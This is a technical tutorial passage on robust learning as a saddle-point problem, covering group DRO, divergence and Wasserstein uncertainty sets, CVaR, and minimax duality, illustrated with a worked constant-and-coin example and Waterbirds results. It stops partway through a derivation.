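# Robust learning as a saddle-point problem: worst-case risk, worst-case regret and the weightings behind them

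## One predictor, many possible test distributions

Robust learning studies predictors that must keep working when the data they are used on differ from their training data. A common approach is to train the predictor against the worst case. Training then becomes a game in which a learner picks a predictor, an opponent picks the conditions under which it has to work, and the learner tries to keep the loss small even under the least favorable conditions. The opponent is often hypothetical. Nobody changes the mix of patients in order to harm a hospital's diagnostic model, but a model that performs tolerably on the worst mix will do at least as well on the mix that actually occurs. In spam filtering or attacks on image classifiers, the opponent may well be a real person.

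### Risk, and how a learner reduces it

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at a label y, such as the kind of bird in it. A loss function assigns each guess a number, larger for worse guesses. The risk of f is its expected loss under one distribution of inputs and labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with abalone, a marine snail whose sex the predictor has to guess from the number of rings on its shell. In the book's slightly tidied population, the rule with the fewest mistakes returns "male" for eight rings or fewer and "female" for nine or more. This rule still makes many mistakes because males and females have similar ring counts. No other rule based on rings alone would make fewer, so part of the risk is unavoidable whichever predictor is used.

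In practice the learner has only n labelled examples, which the usual theory treats as independent draws from a single distribution. The learner can compute the average loss on those examples, the empirical risk, and choose the predictor that makes it smallest. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

minimise (1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)] over all f in F.

Here F is the hypothesis class, the set of predictors from which the learner may choose. It might contain every threshold on the ring count, or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network. A narrow class may contain no good predictor, while a very wide one can fit almost any data. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that neural networks often cover all functions in the idealised limit of infinitely many parameters. The difference between a predictor's risk and its empirical risk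 is called the generalisation gap, and a low empirical risk is useful only if this gap is also small.

For a classifier the natural loss is the zero-one error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of a mistake. This risk is hard to minimise because a tiny change in the classifier's parameters usually changes none of the labels it assigns, so a gradient method has no slope to follow. The minimisation is also NP-hard even for linear rules, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

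Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex stand-in. The usual surrogate for neural networks is cross-entropy, which equals −log p when the classifier gives probability p to the true label. With two labels and p = 0.6, the classifier is right and its zero-one error is 0, but its cross-entropy (in natural logarithms) is 0.51. Raising p to 0.99 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.01. Training can thus keep lowering the surrogate long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on the training set. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that several common surrogates, suitably scaled, are upper bounds on the zero-one error, so a small surrogate risk guarantees a small error rate. However, the predictor in F with the smallest surrogate risk may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

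### When the average misleads

The case for ERM depends on test examples coming from the same distribution as the training examples. When they do not, the problem is called distribution shift. One form is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, treat this as a reweighting of the training data in which the weights depend only on x. In subpopulation shift, as *ProME* (2026) defines it, the proportions of several groups change while the distribution within each group stays fixed.

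A group is any part of the population that someone has chosen to distinguish, such as patients of one hospital, speakers of one dialect, or photographs with one kind of background. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), in its medical setting, groups patients by the combination of tests that clinicians ordered for them. ERM weights each group by its share of the training data. But that share reflects how often clinicians ordered each combination when the data were collected, and clinical habits change.

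Even if the shares never move, a good average can sit on top of a very bad group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, the smallest being waterbirds on land. They did something similar with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, grouping by hair colour and gender, and with MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and where the groups depend on the label and on the presence of words such as "never". Standard networks trained by ERM gave these results:

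| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The CelebA classifier chooses between two hair colours, so on its worst group it does worse than a coin toss. This can go unnoticed because a small group has little effect on average accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose only about 1.2 points of average training accuracy. A rule that uses only the background classifies most of the photographs correctly.

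These networks are old, but the pattern persists. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited gender classifiers on three face datasets, using subgroups formed by crossing demographic attributes with conditions such as illumination and image quality. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst subgroup reached 26.43 percentage points. They also found that an audit by demographic attributes alone can miss large disparities. This limits everything that follows about groups, because protection for the worst group covers only the groups someone thought to define.

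An adversarial perturbation changes the inputs but keeps the mix of groups fixed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely visible change to an image may make a network misclassify it. They searched for the change that maximised the network's prediction error, and found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The opponent replaces x by some x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration of two panda pictures that look identical to the eye, only one of which the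 network labels correctly.

In both settings, the learner must choose one predictor without knowing which of several possible test distributions will apply. The set of those distributions is called the uncertainty set.

### Mixtures, convexity and the order of moves

Suppose there are m groups with distributions P₁, …, Pₘ. A mixture of them is the distribution that results from first picking a group at random, with probability qᵢ for group i, and then drawing an example from that group. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weightings q = (q₁, …, qₘ) is the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two groups and a filled triangle for three. If Rᵢ(f) is the risk of a predictor f on group i, then the risk of f on the mixture is the weighted average q₁R₁(f) + … + qₘRₘ(f).

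Many of these problems are solvable because they are convex. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives the standard definitions for sets and functions. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The simplex is convex because the average of two weightings is also a weighting. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a shallow dip.

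Zero-one error is not convex. Suppose a classifier's score is positive when its label is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss is 1 at a score of −1 and 0 at a score of +1. The line between those two points has height 0.75 at −0.5, but the actual loss there is 1, which is above the line. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores but generally not in the weights of a deep network that computes them, so theorems that assume convexity apply to such networks only by analogy.

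The remaining ingredient is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs describes both sides. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, begins with rock-paper-scissors. A player who has to reveal her move first loses every time to a competent opponent. If she only has to announce a mixed strategy, meaning the probability of each move, she can announce one third for each, and then she is equally likely to win, lose or draw whatever her opponent plays. Going second never hurts, because the second player can always make the move she would have made going first.

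In robust learning the payoff is the loss, which the learner tries to minimize and the opponent tries to maximize. The learner goes first because it must fix its predictor before the test data arrive. When the opponent's options are the m groups, a mixed strategy is a weighting q, a point of the simplex that can represent either the proportions of the groups in a test population or the probabilities with which the opponent picks them. Whether going first puts the learner at a disadvantage depends on whether the game has a saddle point, which is a predictor and a weighting that are each a best response to the other.

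### A constant and a coin

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate this with an example that has two groups and no inputs. In group 1 the value to predict is always 0.1. In group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner predicts a single number f, and its loss is the squared error. The group is unknown at test time; otherwise the learner would predict 0.1 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, and there would be no conflict. Agarwal and Zhang allow only f = 0.3 and f = 0.6, but here f can be any number from 0 to 1, which makes the hypothesis class convex.

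The risk on group 1 is R₁(f) = (f − 0.1)². On group 2 the loss is f² half the time and (1 − f)² the other half, so the risk is R₂(f) = f² − f + 0.5 = (f − 0.5)² + 0.25. The 0.25 is the variance of the coin, which no choice of f can remove.

| f | R₁(f), constant 0.1 | R₂(f), fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
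| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Each column traces a convex curve, with its minimum at f = 0.1 for group 1 and f = 0.5 for group 2. ERM weights each group by its share of the training examples. If nine in ten come from group 1, then with plenty of data ERM returns very nearly the overall mean, f = 0.14. The average risk is then about 0.04, but the risk on group 2 is about 0.38. If the proportions are reversed, ERM returns f = 0.46, even though neither group has changed.

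A learner who does not want the choice of predictor to depend on the group sizes has two natural goals. The first is to minimize the worst-case risk, which is the larger of R₁(f) and R₂(f). The second is to minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the risk on a group minus the smallest risk that any predictor in the class achieves on that group. In this example, the smallest risks are 0 and 0.25, so the worst-case regret is the larger of R₁(f) and R₂(f) − 0.25. The first goal suits problems where loss matters whatever its cause. The second counts only loss that a better choice of predictor could have avoided, so it excludes the loss due to the coin's noise. The two goals may lead to different choices of f. "Regret" has another meaning in online learning, where a player makes a decision in each of many rounds. Hazan defines it as the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed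 decision in hindsight. We call that quantity "online regret" from here on.

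## Robust risk as a maximum over weightings

The robust risk of a predictor f is the largest risk it has under any distribution in the uncertainty set. If every distribution in that set is a reweighting of the training distribution, the definition becomes

robust risk of f = max over w in W of E[w(x, y) · loss(f(x), y)],

where E is the average over the training distribution and W is the set of permitted weightings. Each w is non-negative and averages one. An example with w = 3 counts as if it occurred three times as often, and one with w = 0 drops out. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the f in F with the smallest robust risk. If W contains only the constant weighting w = 1, the robust risk is the ordinary risk. Enlarging W can only raise the maximum. A maximum of convex functions is itself convex, so a loss that is convex in the predictor's parameters gives a convex robust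 risk.

The robust risk bounds the test risk whenever the test distribution belongs to the set, but the robust predictor can still do worse than ERM on some distributions in the set. In the example of the constant and the coin, ERM's f = 0.14 has a robust risk of 0.38 over all mixtures of the two groups, against 0.25 for the robust predictor f = 0.5. But if nine in ten test examples come from the constant group, as in training, f = 0.5 has a risk of 0.17 and f = 0.14 only 0.04. So whether DRO is worth using depends on which shifts are plausible, and we express that judgement through the choice of W.

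The principle goes back at least to the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed a theory of statistical decisions as a game against nature. Minimising the maximum risk was one of its central ideas. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO itself to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of inventory, in which only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance always includes implausible ones. Later work therefore used neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, usually the observed data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) credits Bagnell (2005) and Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) with the neighbourhoods most common in machine learning.

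### Mixtures of known groups

In group DRO the opponent chooses a weighting q of m known groups. For a fixed f, the risk on the resulting mixture is a linear function of q. Moving weight from a group with a lower risk to one with a higher risk always raises it, so the opponent does best by putting everything on the worst group. Geometrically, a linear function on a triangle slopes in one direction and reaches its highest value at a corner (or along a whole edge, if two groups tie). The maximum over infinitely many mixtures is therefore just the largest of m numbers:

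max over q of [q₁R₁(f) + … + qₘRₘ(f)] = max(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)).

At f = 0.3, the constant group has risk 0.04 and the coin group has risk 0.29. A mixture with weight q₂ on the coin group has risk 0.04 + 0.25q₂, which is largest at q₂ = 1. At f = 0.8, the constant group has the higher risk, 0.49 compared with 0.34, so the opponent chooses q₂ = 0. The opponent's choice switches at f = 0.6125, where both groups have a risk of about 0.26.

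A weighting of groups is also a weighting of examples. If group i has share pᵢ in training and qᵢ at test time, each of its examples has weight qᵢ/pᵢ. Waterbirds photographed on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so giving that group the entire test share gives each of its images a weight of about 86.

This set covers every subpopulation shift among the known groups but no other kind of change, such as a hospital buying a new scanner. The method of Sagawa and colleagues needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time. The simplex also contains populations made up entirely of one rare group, which may never occur. If we know that the coin group never exceeds half of the population, we can limit the opponent to q₂ ≤ 0.5, which lowers the robust risk at f = 0.3 from 0.29 to 0.165.

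### Divergence balls

Without group labels, the opponent can reweight individual examples, subject to a limit on how far the result strays from the training distribution P. For another distribution Q, the weight w is the density ratio dQ/dP, which measures how many times likelier an example is under Q than under P. An f-divergence averages a penalty on that ratio. Since f already stands for the predictor, we write the penalty as φ:

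D(Q‖P) = E[φ(w)], with φ convex and φ(1) = 0.

The divergence is zero when w = 1 everywhere. It is never negative, because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The uncertainty set is the ball of radius ρ, which contains all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the two best-known cases, φ(t) = t log t for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² for the χ²-divergence.

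Take five training examples with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, whose mean is 0.7. In a KL ball the worst weights are proportional to exp(loss/λ), where a smaller λ means a sharper focus on the large losses and the radius determines λ. With ρ = 0.315, λ comes out at 1 and the five weights are 0.41, 0.45, 0.56, 0.83 and 2.75. The robust risk is 1.30. It also follows from the general dual formula in Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which for KL reduces to

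min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(loss/λ)].

The formula turns the opponent's maximisation into a minimisation over a single number, which the learner can combine with its own minimisation. It also shows a weakness of KL balls, since the exponential average is infinite if very large losses are too common. A χ² ball is less sensitive to such losses. As long as no weight reaches zero, its robust risk is the mean loss plus √ρ standard deviations. For the five losses and ρ = 0.25, this is 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.69 = 1.05.

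Divergence balls cover joint shifts in inputs and labels, and the only extra information they require is a radius ρ. Choosing ρ is hard because it can't be observed directly. Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose it an open question and offer two heuristics. One sorts the training data by label value into five blocks and keeps the radius that performs best on the worst block's held-out part. The other tunes the radius on a small sample from a subpopulation known to be harder than average.

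A KL ball is also too narrow in one respect, because, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, it excludes every distribution that gives weight to a point where the reference distribution has none. If the reference is the training sample, no photograph outside the sample can count. The ball is too wide in another respect, because it allows any reweighting whose total penalty is small enough, including those that no real change of population would produce. Hu and colleagues also prove that under zero-one error these balls change little about which classifier is best, as a later section explains.

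### Capped weights and the worst share of losses

A simpler restriction is a cap: 0 ≤ w ≤ B for every example. This has a dual formula with a short proof. Take any number η. Since w averages one,

E[w · loss] = η + E[w · (loss − η)] ≤ η + B · E[(loss − η)₊],

where (a)₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because losses below η contribute at most zero and losses above it have weight at most B. Every η thus gives an upper bound on the opponent's payoff. The opponent attains the smallest of these bounds by giving weight B to the largest losses until the total weight runs out, and weight zero to the rest. Hence

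robust risk = min over η of η + B · E[(loss − η)₊].

The result is the mean of the worst 1/B share of the losses, known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). On the five losses, different caps give:

| Cap B | Weights on 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 2.0 | Share that counts | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | all | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | worst half | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 0, 0, 0, 2.5, 2.5 | worst two fifths | 1.40 |
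| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | worst fifth | 2.00 |

For B = 2.5, the formula at η = 0.8 gives 0.8 + 2.5 · (1.2/5) = 1.4. Any η between 0.4 and 0.8 gives the same value, while η = 0.2 and η = 1 both give 1.5. By the same vertex argument as before, the maximum is attained at a corner of the set of allowed weightings. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) uses the fact that when each of the n weights is capped at 1/k, the corners are the uniform distributions on k examples. Here n = 5 and k = 2, so there are ten corners, and the opponent puts weight 1/2 on each of the two examples with the largest losses.

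The cap is easier to interpret than a divergence radius. A group with share α in the training data has weight 1/α when it makes up the whole test population, so B = 1/α covers every group of at least that size, whether or not anyone has identified it. *DORO* (2021) likewise notes that the only information needed in training is the share of the smallest group. In an example from Duchi and Namkoong, several hidden groups have different means but equal noise. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR estimate of the mean approaches the estimate a learner who knew the groups would choose to minimise the worst group's risk.

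This protection without group labels has a drawback. A cap of 86 on Waterbirds covers all mixtures of the four groups, but it also covers every other selection of 56 photographs, including the 56 with the largest losses, some of which may simply be mislabeled. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, contrasts CVaR with a plain quantile, which limits how often failures occur but not how bad they are. If the largest of the five losses rises from 2 to 20, the threshold that separates the worst two from the rest doesn't change, but their mean rises from 1.4 to 10.4. This sensitivity is desirable if the 20 reflects a serious failure and harmful if it comes from an annotator's mistake, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

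### Weights that depend only on the input

Under covariate shift, w depends on x alone, so the opponent cannot single out examples whose labels happen to give a high loss. In the coin group, the loss at f = 0.3 is 0.09 when the coin gives 0 and 0.49 when it gives 1. An opponent with B = 2 who can see the labels puts all the weight on the ones, which gives a robust risk of 0.49. An opponent who can use only the input cannot reweight anything, because this example has no inputs, so the risk stays at 0.29.

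Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, construct a regression problem in which the two opponents lead the learner to different predictors. The learner predicts y as θx, with absolute error as the loss. For 15% of the data, x is negative and y = −x exactly. For the rest, x is positive and y is x plus a lot of noise. ERM picks θ = 1, which suits the majority but has an average loss of 1 on the minority. An opponent who reweights whole examples mostly selects noisy majority points, which no θ can fit. An opponent whose weights depend only on x selects the minority, and the best θ moves close to 0, where the two groups have similar losses.

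The dual formula for capped weights survives in form, with the loss replaced by the conditional risk, the average loss at a given x:

min over η of η + B · E[(E[loss | x] − η)₊].

The conditional risk is unknown. If each input occurs only once in the data, a function of x can give each example any weight, so the sample version reduces to the joint one. Agarwal and Zhang note that divergence balls on the input distribution alone also lack a convenient closed form. One remedy is to collect several labels for each input, which is feasible when human annotators supply them but impossible when each input is a unique patient. Duchi and colleagues develop another, which allows only weightings that vary smoothly with x. Neighbouring inputs then have similar weights, and the noise in their labels averages out. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows, although the results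 of Duchi and colleagues' experiments were better than the bound suggests.

The learner therefore needs to know, or assume, a cap and how smooth the weights are. It must also assume that the relation between x and y is fixed. Duchi and colleagues find this last assumption reasonable when annotators produce the label from x itself. They doubt it for predicting reoffending from the type of crime, because unrecorded factors such as income or location may differ between groups.

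### Sets that move the examples

All the sets so far redistribute weight among examples that could already occur. A Wasserstein ball allows new ones. Imagine the training distribution as piles of sand, which the opponent may shift to form another distribution Q. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each point z to each point z′, and c(z, z′) is the cost of moving one unit that far. The p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, averaged as follows:

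Wₚ(P, Q) = (min over plans of E[c(z, z′)ᵖ])^(1/p).

For p = 1, this is the average distance moved. As p grows, the longest moves count for more, and in the limit, W∞ is the smallest distance d for which some plan moves nothing farther than d. The uncertainty set is a ball containing every Q within a given radius of P. With five photographs and a radius of 0.1, a 1-Wasserstein ball lets the opponent move one photograph by 0.5 and leave the other four alone. An ∞-Wasserstein ball lets the opponent move all five, but none by more than 0.1.

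The adversarial perturbations of the first section are an ∞-Wasserstein ball in which changing a label has infinite cost. Each rule for perturbing the inputs within the budget ε turns the training distribution into a different one, and the uncertainty set is the family of all distributions that such rules, or random mixtures of them, produce. Because the examples share no common budget, the opponent can treat each one separately:

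robust risk = E[max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x̃), y)].

A later section analyses the resulting game.

These sets suit sensor noise, small changes in appearance and deliberate tampering. The learner needs a radius and a measure of distance under which close inputs mean the same thing. Such a measure is hard to find for photographs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes. At radius zero, the set contains only the training sample. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible points, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst point, and the data no longer matter. Perturbation sets become unworkable at a smaller radius. If two photographs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both.

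### Uncertainty inside each group

Group DRO assumes that each group's training distribution is accurate, which is a strong assumption for a group with 56 examples. Two proposals put a Wasserstein ball around every group's distribution and let the opponent mix distributions from these balls. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1-Wasserstein balls. For neural networks, it replaces the fixed radius with a penalty γ per unit of distance, so for each example the opponent looks for the point that maximizes loss − γ · distance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses ∞-Wasserstein balls and measures distance between the network's representations just before its last layer. Its algorithm perturbs those representations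 directly. Some perturbed representations may not correspond to any actual photograph, so this gives an upper bound on the robust risk rather than its exact value.

The vertex argument still applies, with each group's risk replaced by its own robust risk, but a different group may be the worst. At f = 0.6 the coin group has the higher risk, 0.26 against 0.25 for the constant group. If the constant may drift by 0.1 in either direction, the constant group's robust risk becomes (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and it is now the worst group.

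Jo and colleagues report that existing robust methods failed when the only change was which minority examples were used for training and which for testing, while their own did not. This suggests that the extra uncertainty for small groups is real. They set each group's radius proportional to 1/√n, where n is its number of training examples, so a group of 100 has a radius ten times that of a group of 10,000. The smallest groups therefore have the widest balls, but also the fewest examples for checking whether those balls are too wide.

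## Saddle points and the hardest weighting

In group DRO the learner moves first, which may put it at a disadvantage. When the order of moves makes no difference, the robust predictor is also the best predictor for one particular mix of the groups. This reduces a problem about every possible mix to ordinary risk minimisation on a single one.

### Weak duality

Write R(f, q) = q₁R₁(f) + … + qₘRₘ(f) for the risk of f under the weighting q. For any f and any q,

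min over f′ of R(f′, q) ≤ R(f, q) ≤ max over q′ of R(f, q′).

The left side does not depend on f and the right side does not depend on q. The inequality therefore still holds if we pick the q that makes the left side largest and the f that makes the right side smallest:

max over q of min over f of R(f, q) ≤ min over f of max over q of R(f, q).

This inequality is called weak duality. The left side is the risk the learner incurs when the opponent has to choose first, and the right side is the smallest robust risk. The difference between them is the duality gap. Weak duality requires no assumptions about the loss or the class of predictors, so it holds for deep networks as well as linear rules.

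By weak duality, the smallest risk achievable under any weighting is a lower bound on robust risk. In the example of the constant and the coin, the best prediction under equal weights is f = 0.3, with a risk of 0.165, so no predictor in the class has a robust risk below 0.165. This bound is loose, since the smallest robust risk is 0.25, and a different weighting gives a better one.

### The minimax theorem and its premises

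John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap is zero when each player has a finite list of moves and may use a mixed strategy. The expected payoff is then linear in either player's probabilities. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended the result to much more general sets and payoffs. For group DRO the following version is enough. Suppose that

- the risk on each group is convex and continuous in f,
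- the payoff is linear in the weighting,
- the class F and the set of permitted weightings are both convex,
- both sets are compact, which in finitely many dimensions means closed and bounded.

Then the duality gap is zero and the game has a saddle point, a pair (f\*, q\*) with

R(f\*, q) ≤ R(f\*, q\*) ≤ R(f, q\*) for every q and every f.

The first inequality makes q\* a best response to f\*, and the second makes f\* a best response to q\*.

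The premise that the risk is convex is the hardest to satisfy. It holds for squared error in our example and for cross-entropy with a linear model, but not for deep networks. A later section covers what goes wrong in that case.

For mixtures of groups, the payoff is always linear in the weighting. A variant of the coin example shows why this matters. Suppose the opponent names a single number y between 0 and 1, and the loss is (f − y)². A learner who goes second copies y and loses nothing, but one who goes first does best with f = 0.5 and loses 0.25 when the opponent answers with 0 or 1. The theorem does not rule out this gap of 0.25, because it requires the payoff to be concave in y (linear functions count as concave) and here it is convex. If the opponent instead announces a probability distribution over y, the payoff is linear in the probabilities. The opponent can then choose a fair coin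 between 0 and 1, which closes the gap because the learner loses 0.25 even when it goes second.

Compactness guarantees that the best choices exist. The simplex of weightings is always compact, but the set of coefficients of a logistic regression isn't, because they can be any real numbers. Sion shows that one compact side is enough for the two values to be equal, but a saddle point also needs a best choice on the other side. If some linear classifier separates the training labels perfectly, multiplying its coefficients by ever larger constants lowers the cross-entropy towards zero without reaching it, so no best classifier exists. Bounding the size of the coefficients solves this.

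Sion also weakens convexity to quasi-convexity, which requires only that, for every c, the predictors with risk at most c form a convex set. A weighted sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex, so the condition must hold for every mixture of groups, not just for each group.

Some continuity is also necessary. In a counterexample of Sion's, the learner picks a number v and the opponent a number u, both from 0 to 1. The loss is 0 if v = 0 and u is below one half, or if v = 1 and u is at least one half. Otherwise it is 1. A learner who goes second can always get a loss of 0 by choosing v = 0 or v = 1 to suit u. If the learner goes first, the opponent can always make the loss 1. The game meets the other conditions of the theorem, but at v = 1 the loss drops from 1 to 0 when u reaches one half. A payoff that is linear in the weights of finitely many groups can't jump like this.

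### The dual function

The lower bound from a weighting q has a name, the dual function:

D(q) = min over f in F of [q₁R₁(f) + … + qₘRₘ(f)].

D(q) is the risk of the best predictor for a population with proportions q. The hardest weighting is the q that maximises D. At a corner of the simplex, where one group has all the weight, D equals the smallest risk that any predictor in the class achieves on that group.

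D is concave. Take two weightings a and b, and let q = ta + (1 − t)b be a point between them. If f is the best predictor for q, then

D(q) = t · R(f, a) + (1 − t) · R(f, b) ≥ t · D(a) + (1 − t) · D(b),

because f can't beat the best predictor for a under a, or the best predictor for b under b. The proof uses only linearity in the weighting, so D is concave even when the loss is not convex. It follows that a population with a mixture of groups is at least as hard as the average of its groups taken separately. The extra difficulty comes from having to serve them all with one predictor.

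The same function arises in constrained optimisation. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, write DRO as the problem of making a number M as small as possible while keeping every group's risk at or below M. Attaching a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint gives the Lagrangian

M + λ₁(R₁(f) − M) + … + λₘ(Rₘ(f) − M).

For fixed multipliers, the next step is to minimise over f and M. The terms in M add up to M(1 − λ₁ − … − λₘ). Unless the multipliers sum to one, this can be made arbitrarily negative by the choice of M, so only multipliers that sum to one give a useful bound. The terms in M then vanish, leaving D. The opponent's weights are thus the multipliers of the constraints, and each one measures how sensitive the smallest achievable M is to a small change in that group's risk.

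### A robust predictor is optimal for one weighting

Sagawa and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that, when the theorem's premises hold, every solution of the DRO problem also minimises the ordinary risk under some fixed distribution in the uncertainty set. The proof for groups is as follows.

1. The robust risk is a maximum of finitely many continuous functions of f, so it is continuous. Since F is compact, some f\* attains the smallest robust risk.
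2. D is also continuous and the simplex is compact, so some q\* attains the largest value of D.
3. By the minimax theorem these two values are equal, which means that D(q\*) equals the robust risk of f\*.
4. By the definitions of D and of the robust risk, D(q\*) ≤ R(f\*, q\*) ≤ robust risk of f\*. The two ends are equal, so all three quantities are equal.

The first equality, D(q\*) = R(f\*, q\*), means that no predictor has a lower risk than f\* under q\*, which is the proposition. The argument works for any robust solution paired with any hardest weighting. Sagawa and colleagues state the proposition for every convex and compact uncertainty set. On a finite training sample, these sets include the divergence balls and capped weights of the previous section, with weights on examples instead of groups.

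The right proportions for the data are not known beforehand, so we cannot apply the proposition simply by collecting data in those proportions and running ERM. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding them requires solving the dual problem, so reweighting is no easier than DRO itself. Giving each group equal weight is a common shortcut, but in our example it returns f = 0.3, with a robust risk of 0.29 instead of 0.25. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Their networks are not convex, so the proposition does not cover them, but the result is a reason not to assume that equal weights are robust.

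### When groups share the maximal risk

The second equality in step 4 gives a rule about the group risks themselves:

q₁\*R₁(f\*) + … + qₘ\*Rₘ(f\*) = max(R₁(f\*), …, Rₘ(f\*)).

A weighted average equals the maximum only if every value with positive weight equals the maximum. So all groups with positive weight in the hardest weighting have the same risk under f\*, and no group has a higher one. We call this the equalisation rule.

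Słowik and Bottou show the effect in a small classification problem where the majority and the minority have different boundaries between the classes. A linear classifier trained by ERM was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while one trained by DRO was right on 83% and 82%. The two accuracies need not match exactly, because the rule applies to the surrogate loss used in training. Słowik and Bottou report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average weights the two groups equally. If the majority made up 80% of the population, overall accuracy would have fallen from about 89% to 83%.

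The rule doesn't make equal risks a goal. A learner who looks only for a predictor with equal risks on all groups can harm every group, as the coin example below shows.

### Solving the coin example

With two groups a single number describes the weighting. Let q be the weight on group 2, the coin, so that group 1, the constant, has weight 1 − q. The weighted risk is

R(f, q) = (1 − q)(f − 0.1)² + q[(f − 0.5)² + 0.25].

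Setting the derivative in f to zero gives f = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.1 + 0.4q, the mean of the mixed population. Then f − 0.1 = 0.4q and f − 0.5 = −0.4(1 − q), and substituting these gives

D(q) = 0.16(1 − q)q² + 0.16q(1 − q)² + 0.25q = 0.16q(1 − q) + 0.25q.

The term 0.25q is the coin's unavoidable noise multiplied by its weight. The term 0.16q(1 − q) is the extra error from using one prediction for two groups with different means, and it vanishes when either group has all the weight.

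The slope of D is 0.41 − 0.32q, which is still positive (0.09) at q = 1. D therefore rises over the whole interval, and the hardest weighting is q = 1. The best response to it is f = 0.5, and D(1) = 0.25. The robust risk of f = 0.5 is the larger of 0.16 and 0.25, which is also 0.25, so the gap is zero and the pair (f = 0.5, q = 1) is a saddle point.

The two risks differ here, which the rule allows because group 1 has weight zero. Moving to f = 0.6125, where they are equal, would raise group 1's risk by 0.10 and group 2's by 0.01.

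Now reduce the noise in group 2 from 0.25 to 0.08 and keep its mean at 0.5. The outcome might be about 0.22 or 0.78 with equal probability, instead of 0 or 1. The cost of sharing a prediction is unchanged, so

D(q) = 0.16q(1 − q) + 0.08q = 0.24q − 0.16q².

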